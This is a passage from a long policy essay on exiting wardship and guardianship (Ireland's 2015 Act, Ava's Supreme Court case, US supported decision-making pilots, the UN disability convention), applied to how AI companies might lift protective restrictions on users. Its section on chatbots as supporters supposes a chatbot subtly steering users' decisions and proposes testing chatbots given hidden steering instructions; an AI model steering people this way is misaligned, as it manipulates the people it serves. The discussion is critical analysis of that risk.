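The 22 people with a co-decision-maker were not discharged from wardship until they had registered an agreement with the Decision Support Service, and by January 2026 only nine had. Registration requires another capacity assessment, two witnesses and two character references, followed by five weeks in which others can object. The court keeps the person's money until registration is complete.

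Some people were placed under more control than they needed. The researchers attended a random sample of 66 hearings, most by video link. These led to 59 discharges, and the court appointed a representative in 49 of them. In five of the 49, it had found that the person could make decisions with a co-decision-maker, but nobody suitable was willing to be one. The state keeps a list of professional representatives but none of co-decision-makers, so people without a trusted friend or relative get a representative, which is the more restrictive arrangement. The representative must try to decide jointly with the person, but may be a stranger. Some professionals reported first meeting the person after taking on the role.

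The hearings lasted 26 minutes on average, and the shortest took six. Forty of the 66 wards attended, 30 of them remotely. Judges welcomed them and invited them to speak, but the judge and a lawyer did most of the talking. However, a solicitor had normally visited the ward at least twice beforehand and recorded her wishes, and the researchers found that judges gave those wishes great weight. The assessments were a weaker point, because a few were 11 or 12 months old by the time of the hearing and may no longer have reflected what the ward could do.

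Wardship let others decide according to the ward's best interests, while a representative has to be guided by what the person wants and is supervised by the Decision Support Service. Yet the court's orders often covered all of a person's welfare, property and affairs without naming any particular decision. One public official told the researchers that these broad orders had taken autonomy away from some people, who had handled some of their own money as wards and lost that control when they were discharged. Banks also turned some representatives away because the orders were too vague, so the representatives had to go back to court for specific ones.

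Six of the 59 people discharged in the observed hearings were still under detention orders, in places such as a secure hospital or a residential centre. The court can no longer make new detention orders under wardship, so it uses its inherent jurisdiction, a general power that doesn't depend on a particular statute. Lawyers described a huge rise in such cases. One critic thought this was more dangerous than wardship, which at least had clear rules. Hynes is less worried about the safeguards, because judges apply the ones they had developed for wards. Both would presumably prefer a statute. The government had been working on one, but it hadn't passed when the 2015 Act took effect.

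The Supreme Court first considered the new system in the case of a woman it called Ava, who was born in 1996 and has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. She became a ward in October 2022, six months before the new law took effect, although her mother and half-sister objected. When the High Court discharged her in 2026, it gave a professional representative authority over her welfare, property and affairs, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*. Ava had wanted her father in that role. Her half-sister, who had asked to be the representative for welfare decisions, appealed. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal potentially significant to wards of court* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court gave the case priority because it raised issues of public importance.

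Ava's solicitor had taken instructions only from the General Solicitor, who was her committee. Her half-sister argued that Ava needed her own lawyer. The court disagreed because, as a ward, Ava had no legal capacity to instruct a solicitor separately. It also thought a separate solicitor was unnecessary, because the committee itself must find out what she wants, as far as possible, and make sure that the judge hears it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) summarises the October 2026 judgment.

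That hadn't happened properly in her case. The Supreme Court found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles and sent the choice of representative back for a new hearing. Ms Justice Niamh Hyland blamed a failure to carry out the Act's requirements and saw no "inherent defect in the representational model itself".

American lawyers face a similar problem, since a person has to show that she can make decisions while the law treats her as unable to choose her own advocate. Ireland gives the duty to the committee, which can work when the committee takes it seriously. But Ava's case reached the Supreme Court because her half-sister was prepared to fight it. A ward with no relatives, whose committee is also the General Solicitor, would have had nobody to object.

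In August 2026, Ireland told a UN committee that it would keep appointing people to decide for others where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). It is hard to see an alternative for some people, such as those who can't communicate any preference. But if 195 of 250 exits lead to a representative, the number of people discharged is a poor measure of how many are free to make their own decisions. A company could report similarly impressive exit figures by moving users from one restricted version of a chatbot to another.

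What happens after the discharge hearing therefore matters as much as the hearing. Decisis' *Independent decision making representative appointed for young man discharged from wardship* describes a man who wanted his estranged parents to represent him jointly. The judge thought they would never agree and appointed an independent representative instead. But the judge also ordered the Circuit Court to review his capacity within a year, so he won't have to start a case himself to have it reviewed.

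## Can support replace restriction?

Support can probably replace a restriction when a person has trouble understanding a choice or thinking it through. In supported decision-making, she keeps the right to decide, and people she has chosen help her use it. In small American projects, participants reportedly like this arrangement and grow more confident. Hardly anyone has measured whether they are as safe as they would be under a guardian.

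### Signing a lease

In *Supported Decision-Making*, Constanzo, Glen and Krieger describe Cory, a young man from Massachusetts whose mother became his guardian when he turned 18. In 2015 he joined a pilot project that the Center for Public Representation, a non-profit law firm, ran with a care provider called Nonotuck. He chose his parents and sister as supporters, and a judge then ended the guardianship. When Cory learned that he could have his own apartment, he talked it over with his parents. They told him he would have less money, work more hours, and do his own cooking and laundry. "I wanted this experience, and I took the risk," he said.

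Suppose a landlord now sends Cory a 12-page lease. According to the American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates*, a supporter may gather information, explain the options and their likely consequences, tell other people what the person has decided, and help carry out the decision. Cory's sister might read the lease with him and point out that he would owe a year's rent even if he lost his job. His father could work out what would be left of his wages each month, and his mother could ask the landlord who pays for heating. Cory then decides whether to sign. He can do so even if all three think it's a bad idea, whereas a guardian could have refused on his behalf.

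The pilot's model agreement set out what each supporter would do, where the person wanted no help, and how the supporters would work together. The supporters promised to respect his decisions, and he could change his mind about the agreement at any time. Participants signed in front of a notary and celebrated afterwards. Not everyone wants a formal agreement. In a later Massachusetts project, some families felt that putting family relationships in writing went against their culture, and none of the 12 people in a Georgia pilot chose one.

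Supporters are often relatives or friends, but six of the nine people in Cory's pilot chose at least one person who was paid to care for them or worked for Nonotuck. To limit conflicts of interest, an agreement could keep paid supporters out of decisions about services from the agency that paid them.

The landlord might still refuse to deal with Cory. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.264* would require anyone who receives a copy of a supported decision-making agreement to rely on it, and to treat a decision made with a supporter's help as the person's own. Kansas enacted a law on these agreements on April 7, 2026, and it covers housing, according to Open Minds' *Kansas Establishes Supported Decision-Making Agreements For Adults With Disabilities*. The state's bar and bankers' associations had opposed an earlier bill, and the Kansas Judicial Council later studied who would be liable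 when others relied on an agreement.

The law professor Nina Kohn (2021) argues that laws like these give people with disabilities no substantial new rights and mainly protect supporters and the businesses that rely on the agreements. Cory, for example, could legally sign a lease as soon as his guardianship ended. Protecting landlords might make them more willing to rent to him, but it could also leave him with less recourse if a supporter had misled him.

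### The case against testing capacity

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to act on them, for example by signing a lease. The article also requires governments to give people with disabilities access to the support they may need to use this capacity.

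The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, concluded from this that a lack of decision-making skills, real or perceived, must never justify taking away a person's legal capacity. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) separates legal capacity from mental capacity, which means those decision-making skills. They vary from person to person and from one situation to another.

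The committee rejects all three of the usual grounds for stopping someone from making a legal decision. A court might stop Cory from signing a lease because of his diagnosis, because the lease is a bad deal, or because he can't understand and weigh what it commits him to. The third ground, known as the functional test, is the easiest to defend because it assesses whether he can make this particular decision, whatever his diagnosis. The committee objects that states apply the test to people with disabilities in a discriminatory way, and that it presumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of somebody's mind. The charge of discrimination is hard to dismiss, since plenty of tenants sign leases they haven't understood and nobody tests them.

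The committee says that governments must abolish guardianship and every other system of substitute decision-making, and that offering support alongside guardianship isn't enough. If it is right, making guardianship easier to leave is the wrong aim, because regular reviews, an easier burden of proof and a deadline like Ireland's would all shorten a restriction that the court should never have imposed. The committee does want people to be able to leave support. It says governments should train them to recognise when they need less of it. They can also dismiss a supporter at any time, without anyone else certifying that they are ready.

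The American projects rest on a more modest argument. Constanzo and colleagues reason that good support makes up for a person's limited mental capacity, so a court no longer has grounds to appoint a guardian. Cory's petition included reports from a social worker, a doctor, a psychologist and a psychiatrist, who each said he could make his own decisions with support. In effect he passed a capacity test with help, while the committee would have wanted no test. In 2012 a New York court similarly held that anyone seeking a guardian for a person with an intellectual disability must show that she could not live safely with help from family, friends and professionals.

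This difference limits what the pilots can prove. Cory's success is a good reason to try support before guardianship, but it doesn't show what should happen to someone who can't understand a decision even with excellent support.

### When somebody else has to decide

A woman in a coma can't choose a treatment, however much help she has. The committee says that when nobody can discover a person's wishes after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of what they think is best for the person. For instance, her sister might recall that the woman had always refused blood transfusions.

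People who would keep substitute decisions for some cases can reply that somebody still has to interpret the person's wishes and then consent to the treatment, which looks like a substitute decision made by a better standard. The committee has also made its position harder to defend by widening its definition of substitute decision-making. The 2014 definition required three features: the person loses legal capacity, someone else can choose the decision-maker against her will, and the decision-maker follows her supposed best interests. In a correction, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2018) changed the "and" in this list to "or", so one feature is now enough. Ireland's decision-making representatives, who took over for most of the wards the court discharged, must follow the person's wishes, so the original definition might not have covered them. The new one does,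 because a court can appoint a representative whom the person doesn't want, as it did for Ava. It would also seem to cover a court that chose an interpreter for the woman in the coma.

Cases of grave risk are harder because the person expresses a view. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode stops eating because he believes his food is poisoned. The committee says his decisions should be respected even in a crisis, regards forced treatment as a violation of Article 12, and insists that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes. But the man may very much want to be alive next month. Respecting his refusal would defeat that wish, and he can't see the conflict because he is wrong about the food.

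The committee's best answer is advance planning. While he is well, he could write down what he wants others to do if this happens, and when those instructions should start and stop. That would help someone who has had such episodes before, but people usually don't have a plan in place for a first episode.

The disagreement is partly about whether courts can be trusted with an exception. Nearly every US state tells judges to remove only the rights they must, but the bar association cites a 2005 study of public guardianship programmes in which courts issued limited orders in at most 7% of cases. The committee could fairly say that a power meant for people in comas is used on people like Cory. Still, abolishing the power would leave the comatose woman's doctors with nobody clearly entitled to decide for her. It seems better to keep substitute decisions for people whose wishes nobody can discover,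 or who face grave and immediate harm that they can't understand even with help, and to authorise one decision at a time.

English practice may be moving towards combining support with decisions made by someone else. *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, a review of 40 guidance documents, found that most treat support as a way to help someone reach mental capacity, but that recent proposals would also require it when someone else makes the decision. The committee hasn't softened its view, and in 2025 it criticised Finland for the large number of people under guardianship, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025).

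### What the pilots found

| Pilot | People using support | What the organisers report |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, from 2014 | 9 | 72 supported decisions, and no abuse, neglect or financial exploitation |
| Massachusetts, from 2017 | About 25 | Most of the five partner organisations made support part of their regular work |
| Georgia, from 2018 | 12 | The same office also helped five people end their guardianships |
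| Virginia, reported in 2021 | 10, of whom 9 gave interviews | All nine said they made better decisions |

The first Massachusetts pilot is the most informative because an outside research institute evaluated it for two years. Participants told the researchers about 72 decisions, of which 19 concerned health care and 15 money, the areas that often lead to guardianship. Participants were satisfied with their supporters, and the researchers heard that others had respected the person's preferences in all 72 decisions.

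But these nine people were not a typical group. Nonotuck's staff chose 20 people from nearly 100 clients' files. Ten joined, and one died before signing an agreement. Only two of the remaining nine had guardians, so for most of the group support took the place of a possible restriction, not an existing one. All but one also named someone to make medical decisions if they lost the capacity to make their own, so the pilot still allowed for substitute decisions.

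The finding about abuse is welcome, but the group was too small to show that abuse is rare. If supporters abused one person in ten, a random group of nine would include no victims about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Participants thought that choosing supporters they trusted, and having more than one, made abuse less likely. That is plausible, though people can misjudge whom to trust.

Virginia's results are weaker still. In The Arc of Northern Virginia and The Burton Blatt Institute's *I learned that I have a voice in my future* (2021), the project's own staff asked participants whether the project had helped them make better decisions, and all nine said yes. Staff also asked whether relationships with family and friends had become better or worse, and recorded the result as "Yes: 9", which could mean either, though the comments make it clear that people meant better. Four participants communicated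 by spelling or with a letter board. If someone else holds or steadies the board, it can be hard to know whose answer it is.

The participants' comments are more persuasive than the totals. Seven of the nine said that, before the project, other people had made their decisions for them. One said they hadn't practised deciding because they didn't think they could. Three of the four who had guardians now wanted to change or end the guardianship.

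All nine supporters interviewed in Virginia were women, and five were in their sixties. This fits the objection Dionne (2023) raises in *The burdens of Supported Decision Making will fall primarily on women*. She is a guardian of her 18-year-old daughter, who has autism and intellectual disability. The supporters' ages also raise the question of who will take over when they die. The Georgia pilot tried to address this by recruiting people without close family support and matching them with community volunteers.

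Constanzo and her colleagues describe no comparison group for any of their pilots, and the Virginia project compared people only with their own earlier experience. A year of attention from friendly staff might make people more confident even without a supporter. Constanzo and her colleagues also ran the projects they describe, although they took no part in the outside evaluation.

Support may remain useful well into a person's decline. Agnes, a woman in her late seventies with dementia, kept an old friend as her supporter through several hospital stays and could still express her preferences shortly before she died in 2021. One case can't show how often this works. Trends in State Courts' *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2023) suggests that for older people with dementia, support may delay stricter measures but not prevent them permanently.

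### Did anyone measure safety?

Reviews of the wider research don't fill the gap. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers on adults with intellectual disabilities, 69 of them qualitative, and found little research on particular methods of support. *Decision making by people with intellectual disabilities* reviewed 33 articles published up to 2023 and found that trusted relationships were critical and that people still faced many restrictions. Interviews are a good way to learn what support is like, but they can't show whether it prevents evictions or stolen savings.

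The nearest thing to a safety measure comes from mental health care. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, reviewed 140 articles on ways to involve patients in planning their treatment, including plans for what to do in a crisis. Nine of the studies measured outcomes related to suicide:

- Three measured suicidal thoughts and found that they fell significantly. One of these compared patients with others who had the usual care.
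- Two compared self-harm with usual care and found no significant difference, though one had recruited too few people to detect one reliably.
- For suicide attempts, one study found a significant fall after the intervention, but two comparisons with usual care did not.

These results give no sign that giving patients a bigger say in their treatment endangers them, but there are too few studies to rule it out. The studies also tested planning as an addition to care, which is a much smaller change than removing a guardian.

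None of the pilots compared the harm to people who had support with the harm to similar people under guardianship. A court with a long backlog, like Ireland's, could make this comparison possible by hearing cases in random order. Researchers could then compare people who already had support with those still waiting, and record debts, injuries and thefts as well as satisfaction.

Cost is another obstacle. New York's project had a five-year grant of $1.5 million, and the Center for Public Representation concluded that organisations would struggle to support large numbers of people without dedicated funding. Software could be far cheaper, so it is tempting to give some of the work to a chatbot.

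### What support could replace in AI products

When ChatGPT becomes more cautious with a distressed adult, she keeps her legal capacity and can still, for example, sign a lease. The Convention also binds governments rather than OpenAI. But the committee's approach is still useful for any protective restriction, because it suggests asking what help would let the person make the choice herself.

The best substitute for a hidden note might be a plan that the distressed adult writes while he is well. He could ask ChatGPT to be careful about medication for three weeks after he mentions suicide, to tell him when it is doing so, and to suggest that he ring his sister. He would choose when this caution starts and ends, as the committee recommends for advance instructions. The crisis plans that Francis and colleagues reviewed make this worth testing, although clinicians helped patients write many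 of them. Unlike a trusted contact, whom OpenAI alerts when reviewers see a serious danger, his sister would help when he asked her to.

A plan couldn't replace everything. Somebody in a first crisis won't have a plan, so OpenAI would still need a default. But for a man who has been through a crisis before, a plan could replace a restriction he can't see with one he chose.

The 17-year-old could take over some of her settings. When she seems to be dodging an assignment, ChatGPT could explain that copying an answer will probably teach her less, and then let her decide. Explanation can't replace the block on sexual roleplay, which rests partly on her age rather than on what she understands. The committee's argument doesn't help her much either, because the committee asks governments to respect the wishes of children with disabilities on an equal basis with other children's, and doesn't claim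 that children should have all the rights of adults. A teenager who can't turn to her parents could still benefit from choosing another adult to consult, such as an aunt or a teacher.

Support can't replace the security analyst's restriction, because that restriction protects other people. But it could help her apply for access, for example by showing her which evidence is missing.

A pause is most useful before an action that is hard to undo. Suppose a bank's AI system blocks large transfers by a customer with early dementia. It could instead restate the transfer in plain words, wait a day, and offer to bring in a nephew she had named. If she still wanted to send the money, the system would allow the transfer. This would give her more freedom, but she could lose her savings if a fraudster had coached her or if the nephew was the thief. Naming a second person would reduce that danger.

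The bank could also apply the one-day wait to every customer who makes a large payment to a new recipient. The committee accepts limits on legal capacity that apply to everyone on the same basis, such as those for bankruptcy or criminal conviction. A universal delay would protect the woman with dementia without anyone testing or labeling her, and it would probably save some other customers from fraud too. It would also inconvenience customers who need to pay quickly, for example to buy a car.

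### Could a chatbot be the supporter?

A chatbot could do much of what Cory's family does. It could explain the clause about the deposit repeatedly and at any hour. Francis and colleagues already count digital tools as a possible form of support. In one study they reviewed, many patients said that a symptom tracker in such a tool helped them feel more in control of their care. This suggests people may welcome software in this role, but it doesn't show whether the software influences their decisions.

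The committee says undue influence is present when a supporter's dealings with the person show signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. A chatbot could steer Cory without any obvious sign of these. It might describe the cheaper apartment first, or spend four sentences on the risks of living alone and one on the pleasure of having his own front door. Human supporters do this too. Cory's parents decided which facts to give him and presumably had feelings about his moving out. Since it would be unreasonable to demand that supporters have no influence, a fairer standard is that Cory can notice the influence, hear another view and reject the advice.

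That standard may be harder for a chatbot to meet than for Cory's mother. Cory has known her all his life and can guess when she is worrying too much. He doesn't know a company's motives that well, and the company may replace the model just as he is getting used to it. A biased model could also mislead far more people than a biased parent, by pushing thousands of tenants towards the same kind of lease.

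Some of the pilots' safeguards would carry over. If a paid carer should stay out of decisions about her own agency, ChatGPT shouldn't be a user's only adviser on whether to pay for ChatGPT or ask OpenAI to lift a limit. Having several supporters would also help, but two chatbots might share the same bias, so at least one should be a person. The committee also wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. That is difficult when the support happens in a private chat, unless the user chooses to share it.

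Cory might also never learn to manage without the chatbot. The committee wants support to build skills so that people need less of it later. The Turkish students who practised maths with an AI tutor lost their lead once they had to work alone, and something similar could happen with leases. A chatbot that sometimes asked Cory to explain a clause in his own words might help him more than one that always summarised it.

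Researchers could test for steering by asking volunteers what matters most to them in a home, then randomly giving them a chatbot, a trained person or a plain-language leaflet to help them choose between two made-up leases. Half of the chatbots would have a hidden instruction to favour the cheaper apartment, and the other half to favour the larger one. If the volunteers' choices followed the hidden instruction rather than their own priorities, the chatbot would be a poor supporter. The researchers should also ask volunteers who used a chatbot to guess which instruction it had. If most couldn't tell, warning users to watch out for bias would do little to protect them.

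## What should the criteria be, and who should apply them?

Apthorpe and colleagues acknowledge that age is only a second-best trigger for a restriction. They suggest that the best approach might be to assess whether each person is capable or vulnerable and apply the rules that fit. Some 14-year-olds might be fully able to make a contract and some 22-year-olds might not, so a cutoff at 18 would misclassify both. Testing people directly might prevent some of those mistakes, but it would greatly increase administrative costs and introduce different errors.

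Parents and specialists look at maturity as well as age. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology excerpts from real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Several said that maturity, rather than age, should decide what a teenager may do. Twelve thought romantic conversations could be acceptable under the right conditions, while six thought them unacceptable for anyone under 18. The participants strongly agreed that sexually explicit conversations were wrong for all minors, so even those who cared most about maturity wanted some limits to apply to every minor. The interviews can't show whether more mature teenagers come to less harm.

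A company can use both age and a test, offering the test at a set age and lifting the restrictions early for those who pass. The test needs to be more accurate if its mistakes would do more harm.

### How sure should a company be?

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people aged 17 apply to leave a teen version early, and 600 of them are ready. Of the ready applicants, 90% pass the company's test, as do 20% of the unready ones. Then 540 ready and 80 unready applicants pass, so about 87% of those who pass are ready.

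Whether 87% is enough depends on which mistake is worse. Let L be the cost of releasing an unready person and H the cost of holding back a ready one. If the chance that an applicant is ready is p, releasing her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and holding her back has an expected cost of p × H. Releasing her is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

p > L / (L + H)

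If L is four times H, the bar is 4/5, or 80%, and one pass is enough. If L is nine times H, the bar is 90% and one pass isn't enough.

The company could then require applicants to pass a second test. If that test has the same pass rates and its errors are independent of the first, 486 ready and 16 unready people will pass both, so 97% of those who pass will be ready. But 114 ready applicants will have failed at least one test, compared with 60 who failed the first. The errors also probably won't be independent. A teenager whose brother coached her for the first test will also do better on the second, so the second test should measure something different.

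Retakes have the opposite effect. If applicants need only one pass in two attempts, 36% of the unready ones get through, and the share of successful applicants who are ready falls to just over 80%. With three attempts it falls to 75%, so a company that wants to be 80% sure that a successful applicant is ready can't let people retake the same test until they pass.

Passing the same test is also weaker evidence of readiness in a group where fewer people are ready. If only 200 of 1,000 children aged 13 are ready, and 180 of those pass along with 160 who are not ready, a child who passes is only about 53% likely to be ready. That is a good reason to keep age in the criterion even when there is a test.

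Doctors face a similar problem when they aren't sure whether a patient has a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. With an 80% bar, the invented test for teenagers is useful only if between 47% and 97% of the group are ready. Below 47%, even someone who passes is less than 80% likely to be ready. Above 97%, even someone who fails is more than 80% likely to be ready, so the company might as well release everyone without testing. The cost and intrusiveness of the test narrow this range further.

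The hard part is deciding on L and H, which means judging how much worse one teenager's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot is than another's year without a tool she could have used well. Someone who thinks it is one and a half times as bad will set the bar at 60%, while someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad will set it at 95%. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it does make clear what the disagreement is about. It can also include moral claims. On the soft-paternalist view, restricting a competent adult for his own good wrongs him, so H should be higher for him than for a child, and the bar lower.

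### What evidence should count?

A company could judge readiness by how long someone has been under the restriction, their age, a test, their record of use, or a human reviewer's assessment of their case.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Cost to privacy | Coaching and faking | Can a restricted person provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time served | Good only if the problem usually passes with time | Very low | Someone can leave the account unused | Yes |
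| Age | Fair for groups, poor for individuals | Depends on the check | Easy if users declare their own age | Yes |
| Test | Unknown until researchers validate it | Low if the company keeps only the result | A friend or another chatbot can help | Yes, if it uses mock situations |
| Record of use | Better for habits than for new situations | High | Users can take risky conversations elsewhere | Only for what the restricted version allows |
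| Individual review | Depends on the reviewer | High | Applicants can rehearse answers | Partly |

Ending a restriction after a set time suits a crisis better than a lack of skill. A suicidal crisis often eases with time, but a teenager doesn't learn to spot a source the AI invented just by waiting. In driving, too, the clearest benefit of the waiting period was keeping beginners out of danger rather than building their skill.

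Age seems the most objective criterion, but age checks may be much less reliable. In the US government tests that Apthorpe and colleagues cite, even the best face-based models estimated that half of 17-year-olds were over 18. Identity documents are more accurate, but they reveal much more than a date of birth.

Tests that ask for facts are easy to cheat on. Apthorpe and colleagues describe a proposal to check the age of users who say they were born in 1977 by showing them a cartoon from 1985 and asking them to name the character, but anybody could look up the answer. A quiz about AI would have the same weakness, since a teenager could ask another chatbot. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues suggested that teenagers take a short course before they start using AI companions, to learn that the AI has no emotions and how to leave an uncomfortable conversation. The course sounds like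 a sensible introduction, but a teenager who knows that a chatbot has no feelings can still stay up until three in the morning talking to it.

A mock conversation would be harder to fake. The chatbot could flatter the teenager, cite a study that doesn't exist and then beg her not to log off, and the company could see how she responds. The scenario could be different each time. But she would know it was a test, and might be far more careful than she is at home.

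The company would learn more about her habits from her record of use. The specialists whom Yu and colleagues interviewed looked for patterns over time, such as several hours of use a day that interfered with school, family and hobbies. But if a company judges teenagers by their conversations, they have a reason to hold the revealing ones elsewhere. The company could intrude less by counting only hours and times of day, and only for teenagers who ask for an early exit. Even then, good behaviour in a guarded product may be misleading, as with the Turkish students whose excellent practice scores did not carry over to the exam.

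A reviewer can consider circumstances that forms don't cover, such as a bereavement or an unusual job. But two reviewers may reach different decisions about the same person, and confident, fluent applicants will probably do best. Review therefore suits appeals and high-risk access better than decisions about millions of ordinary users.

### Proving a skill without being allowed to practise it

A restriction can prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. If a guardian pays all of someone's bills, for example, that person can't show that they can manage money. Similarly, a teenager who has only used a restricted chatbot has no record of using a less restricted one. Mock situations help, but a limited trial would probably be more convincing. The company could turn on one feature for a month, tell her what it will look at, and then decide whether to leave the feature on.

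If the company lifts a restriction only for people who pass its test, it never learns how many of those who failed would have been fine. The test could be far too strict without anybody noticing. For a feature with little danger, such as voice mode, the company could also lift the restriction for a randomly chosen few who narrowly failed and compare them with those who narrowly passed. It shouldn't do this with sexual roleplay for minors or tools for attacking power grids, so it will have to accept knowing less in those cases.

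### If nobody applies

When people have to apply for an exit, very few do, even when it would help them a lot. In Michigan, people with some convictions can apply for an expungement, which clears the conviction from their public record. Prescott and Starr (2020) found in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* that only 6.5% of those legally eligible obtained one within five years. Their data included everyone in the state who had received an expungement by March 2014, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

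Successful applicants' later crime rates compared favourably with the general population's, and within a year their wages were more than 22% higher than expected from their earlier wage trend. This suggests that the application process held back many people who posed little danger. However, the successful applicants may have been unusually settled to begin with, so everyone else might not have done as well.

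We can compare defaults using the invented group of 1,000 teenagers, counting each ready person held back as one unit of harm and each unready person released as four.

| What happens by default | Ready people held back | Unready people released | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must apply, and 6.5% of the ready ones do so successfully | 561 | 0 | 561 |
| The company tests everyone | 60 | 80 | 380 |
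| The restriction lapses with no check | 0 | 400 | 1,600 |

Relying on applications does worse than testing everyone, even if we generously assume that no unready person is released. Letting the restriction lapse without a check does worst, because only 60% of the group are ready and the threshold is 80%. Automatic expiry makes sense only once enough people are ready.

The formula can also help choose an expiry date. Suppose that each week 30% of the people still in a suicidal crisis recover (another invented figure). After four weeks 76% will have recovered, and after five weeks 83%, so if the bar is 80%, a safety note should lapse after five weeks. OpenAI would need evidence about real recovery rates to do this properly, and should publish the evidence it uses.

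When a company restricts an adult for his own good, the restriction should lapse by default unless the company renews it and gives reasons, because he may not know about it or may be too unwell to apply to have it lifted. As under the uniform guardianship act, most of the burden of proof would then fall on whoever wants the restriction to continue. Each renewal should require evidence newer than the last decision, or the company could keep repeating the same reasons. The company should also tell him when it renews the restriction, and the number of renewals should be limited.

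The security analyst should still have to apply, because other people bear the risk if OpenAI wrongly approves her, but OpenAI could at least give her a deadline for its decision. For teenagers, the two defaults can be combined, so that the restriction lapses at 18 but those who want it lifted earlier can apply.

### Lifting part of a restriction

A company can accept less certainty that someone is ready when it lifts only part of a restriction, because less can go wrong. Suppose that wrongly switching off a teenager's homework reminders is as bad as wrongly leaving them on. L then equals H, and the bar is 50%. In the invented group of 1,000, 60% are ready, so everyone could switch the reminders off without taking a test. Franker answers about health might need an 80% bar, and teenagers would then have to pass a test to get them.

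Apthorpe and colleagues point out that an age rule could require parental consent for users under a certain age, or turn on a protective setting that they can change, instead of allowing or forbidding something outright. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues wanted tiers that open gradually, with flirting and hand-holding in an early one, for instance. They thought labels such as "Level 1" would be useless to parents, and wanted five to ten concrete examples in each tier. They also expected different families to make different choices.

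Somebody has to explain and maintain each tier. A company with 12 tiers would confuse most parents, and many would leave the settings unchanged. Three or four tiers seem more realistic.

### Bringing a restriction back

Sometimes a company will lift a person's restrictions too early, or the person will have another crisis. Yu and colleagues found that parents and specialists disagreed about what should count as a warning. Parents tended to treat a single mention of self-harm or flirtation as high risk. The specialists cared more about whether it was repeated or getting worse, though several thought any explicit mention of suicide needed a response.

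False alarms are a strong reason to require a pattern before bringing back a long restriction. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a user in 1% of weeks. If one flag is enough to bring back the restriction, the user has about a 41% chance of at least one mistaken restriction in a year. If the company requires flags in two separate weeks of the same four-week period, the chance is below 1%. These calculations assume independent errors, which is optimistic because some users, such as crime novelists, may set off the detector every week.

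If somebody has just described a plan to kill himself, ChatGPT should respond to that immediately, because waiting for a pattern would be reckless. But it doesn't have to follow a strong response with weeks of guarded answers.

A returning restriction should cover only what went wrong. If a teenager's late-night use becomes a problem after she gets voice mode, the company could bring back quiet hours and leave her other settings alone. The company should also set the threshold for lifting a restriction higher than the threshold for bringing it back. If both were 80%, a person whose estimated readiness moves between 79% and 81% could gain and lose the same feature every week.

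People should be able to regain access more quickly when they lost it for a trivial reason. For example, a professional might lose Daybreak access because she removed her last security key. If nothing else has changed, her access could resume as soon as she registers a new key, perhaps after a check that nobody has taken over the account.

### Who sets the bar?

AI companies have their own reasons to make the criteria for lifting restrictions too strict or too lenient. A company gains revenue when it gives more people full access, which encourages it to lift restrictions early. But it may face a lawsuit if someone comes to harm after their restrictions are lifted, while someone who gets unhelpful answers for a month will probably just be annoyed. Revenue could matter more to the company when the user is a 17-year-old who might move to a competitor, while fear of a lawsuit is more likely to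 decide the case of a man who was suicidal last week.

Suppose a law fines a company heavily for every minor it wrongly lets through, but not for the people it wrongly holds back. If the company then treats the first mistake as 99 times as bad as the second, the certainty it requires that an applicant is ready rises to 99%. In the invented example, applicants would need to pass three independent tests to meet that bar, and 163 of the 600 ready ones would fail at least one. The company might well decide that three tests aren't worth the trouble and abolish early exit.

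A restriction can also become a source of income. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) describes an Indiana bill to end mandatory licences for barbers, cosmetologists and several other occupations. Critics objected that the state would lose more than $1 million in licence fees. An AI company that lifts restrictions only for customers on a paid plan has a similar incentive to keep the ordinary version restricted. The company might not act on that incentive, but it is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

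A regulator, the company and an outside body could divide the work. The regulator would consult the people affected, then decide how to weigh the two mistakes and which features need strict criteria. The company would apply the criteria, since it has the accounts and the data. The outside body would hear appeals and audit a sample of decisions, including releases, because people released too early rarely complain. A levy on all the companies could pay for this body, so that it wouldn't depend on any one of them for business.

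A regulator may also set the bar too high, because the public will blame it far more readily for one teenager's death than for a thousand teenagers' lost opportunities. Requiring it to publish estimates of both kinds of mistake would help a little. The law could also protect a company from liability for releasing someone from the restrictions if it had applied the approved criteria properly and reported its error rates. This would remove some of the pressure to keep everyone restricted, but it would also give the company less reason to do more than the criteria required.

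An appeal is only useful if the person knows what to answer, so the company should give the main reason for its decision. Someone who took no part in that decision should reconsider the case by a fixed date. If a face scan wrongly classifies an 18-year-old as a minor, she should be able to offer different evidence, such as a letter from her college. While she waits, the company could give her access to features that would do little harm if she turned out to be 16.

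### Should the rule itself expire?

Even a rule with good exit criteria can outlast its usefulness. A legislature can guard against this with a sunset clause. Gersen explains in a law review article that such a clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

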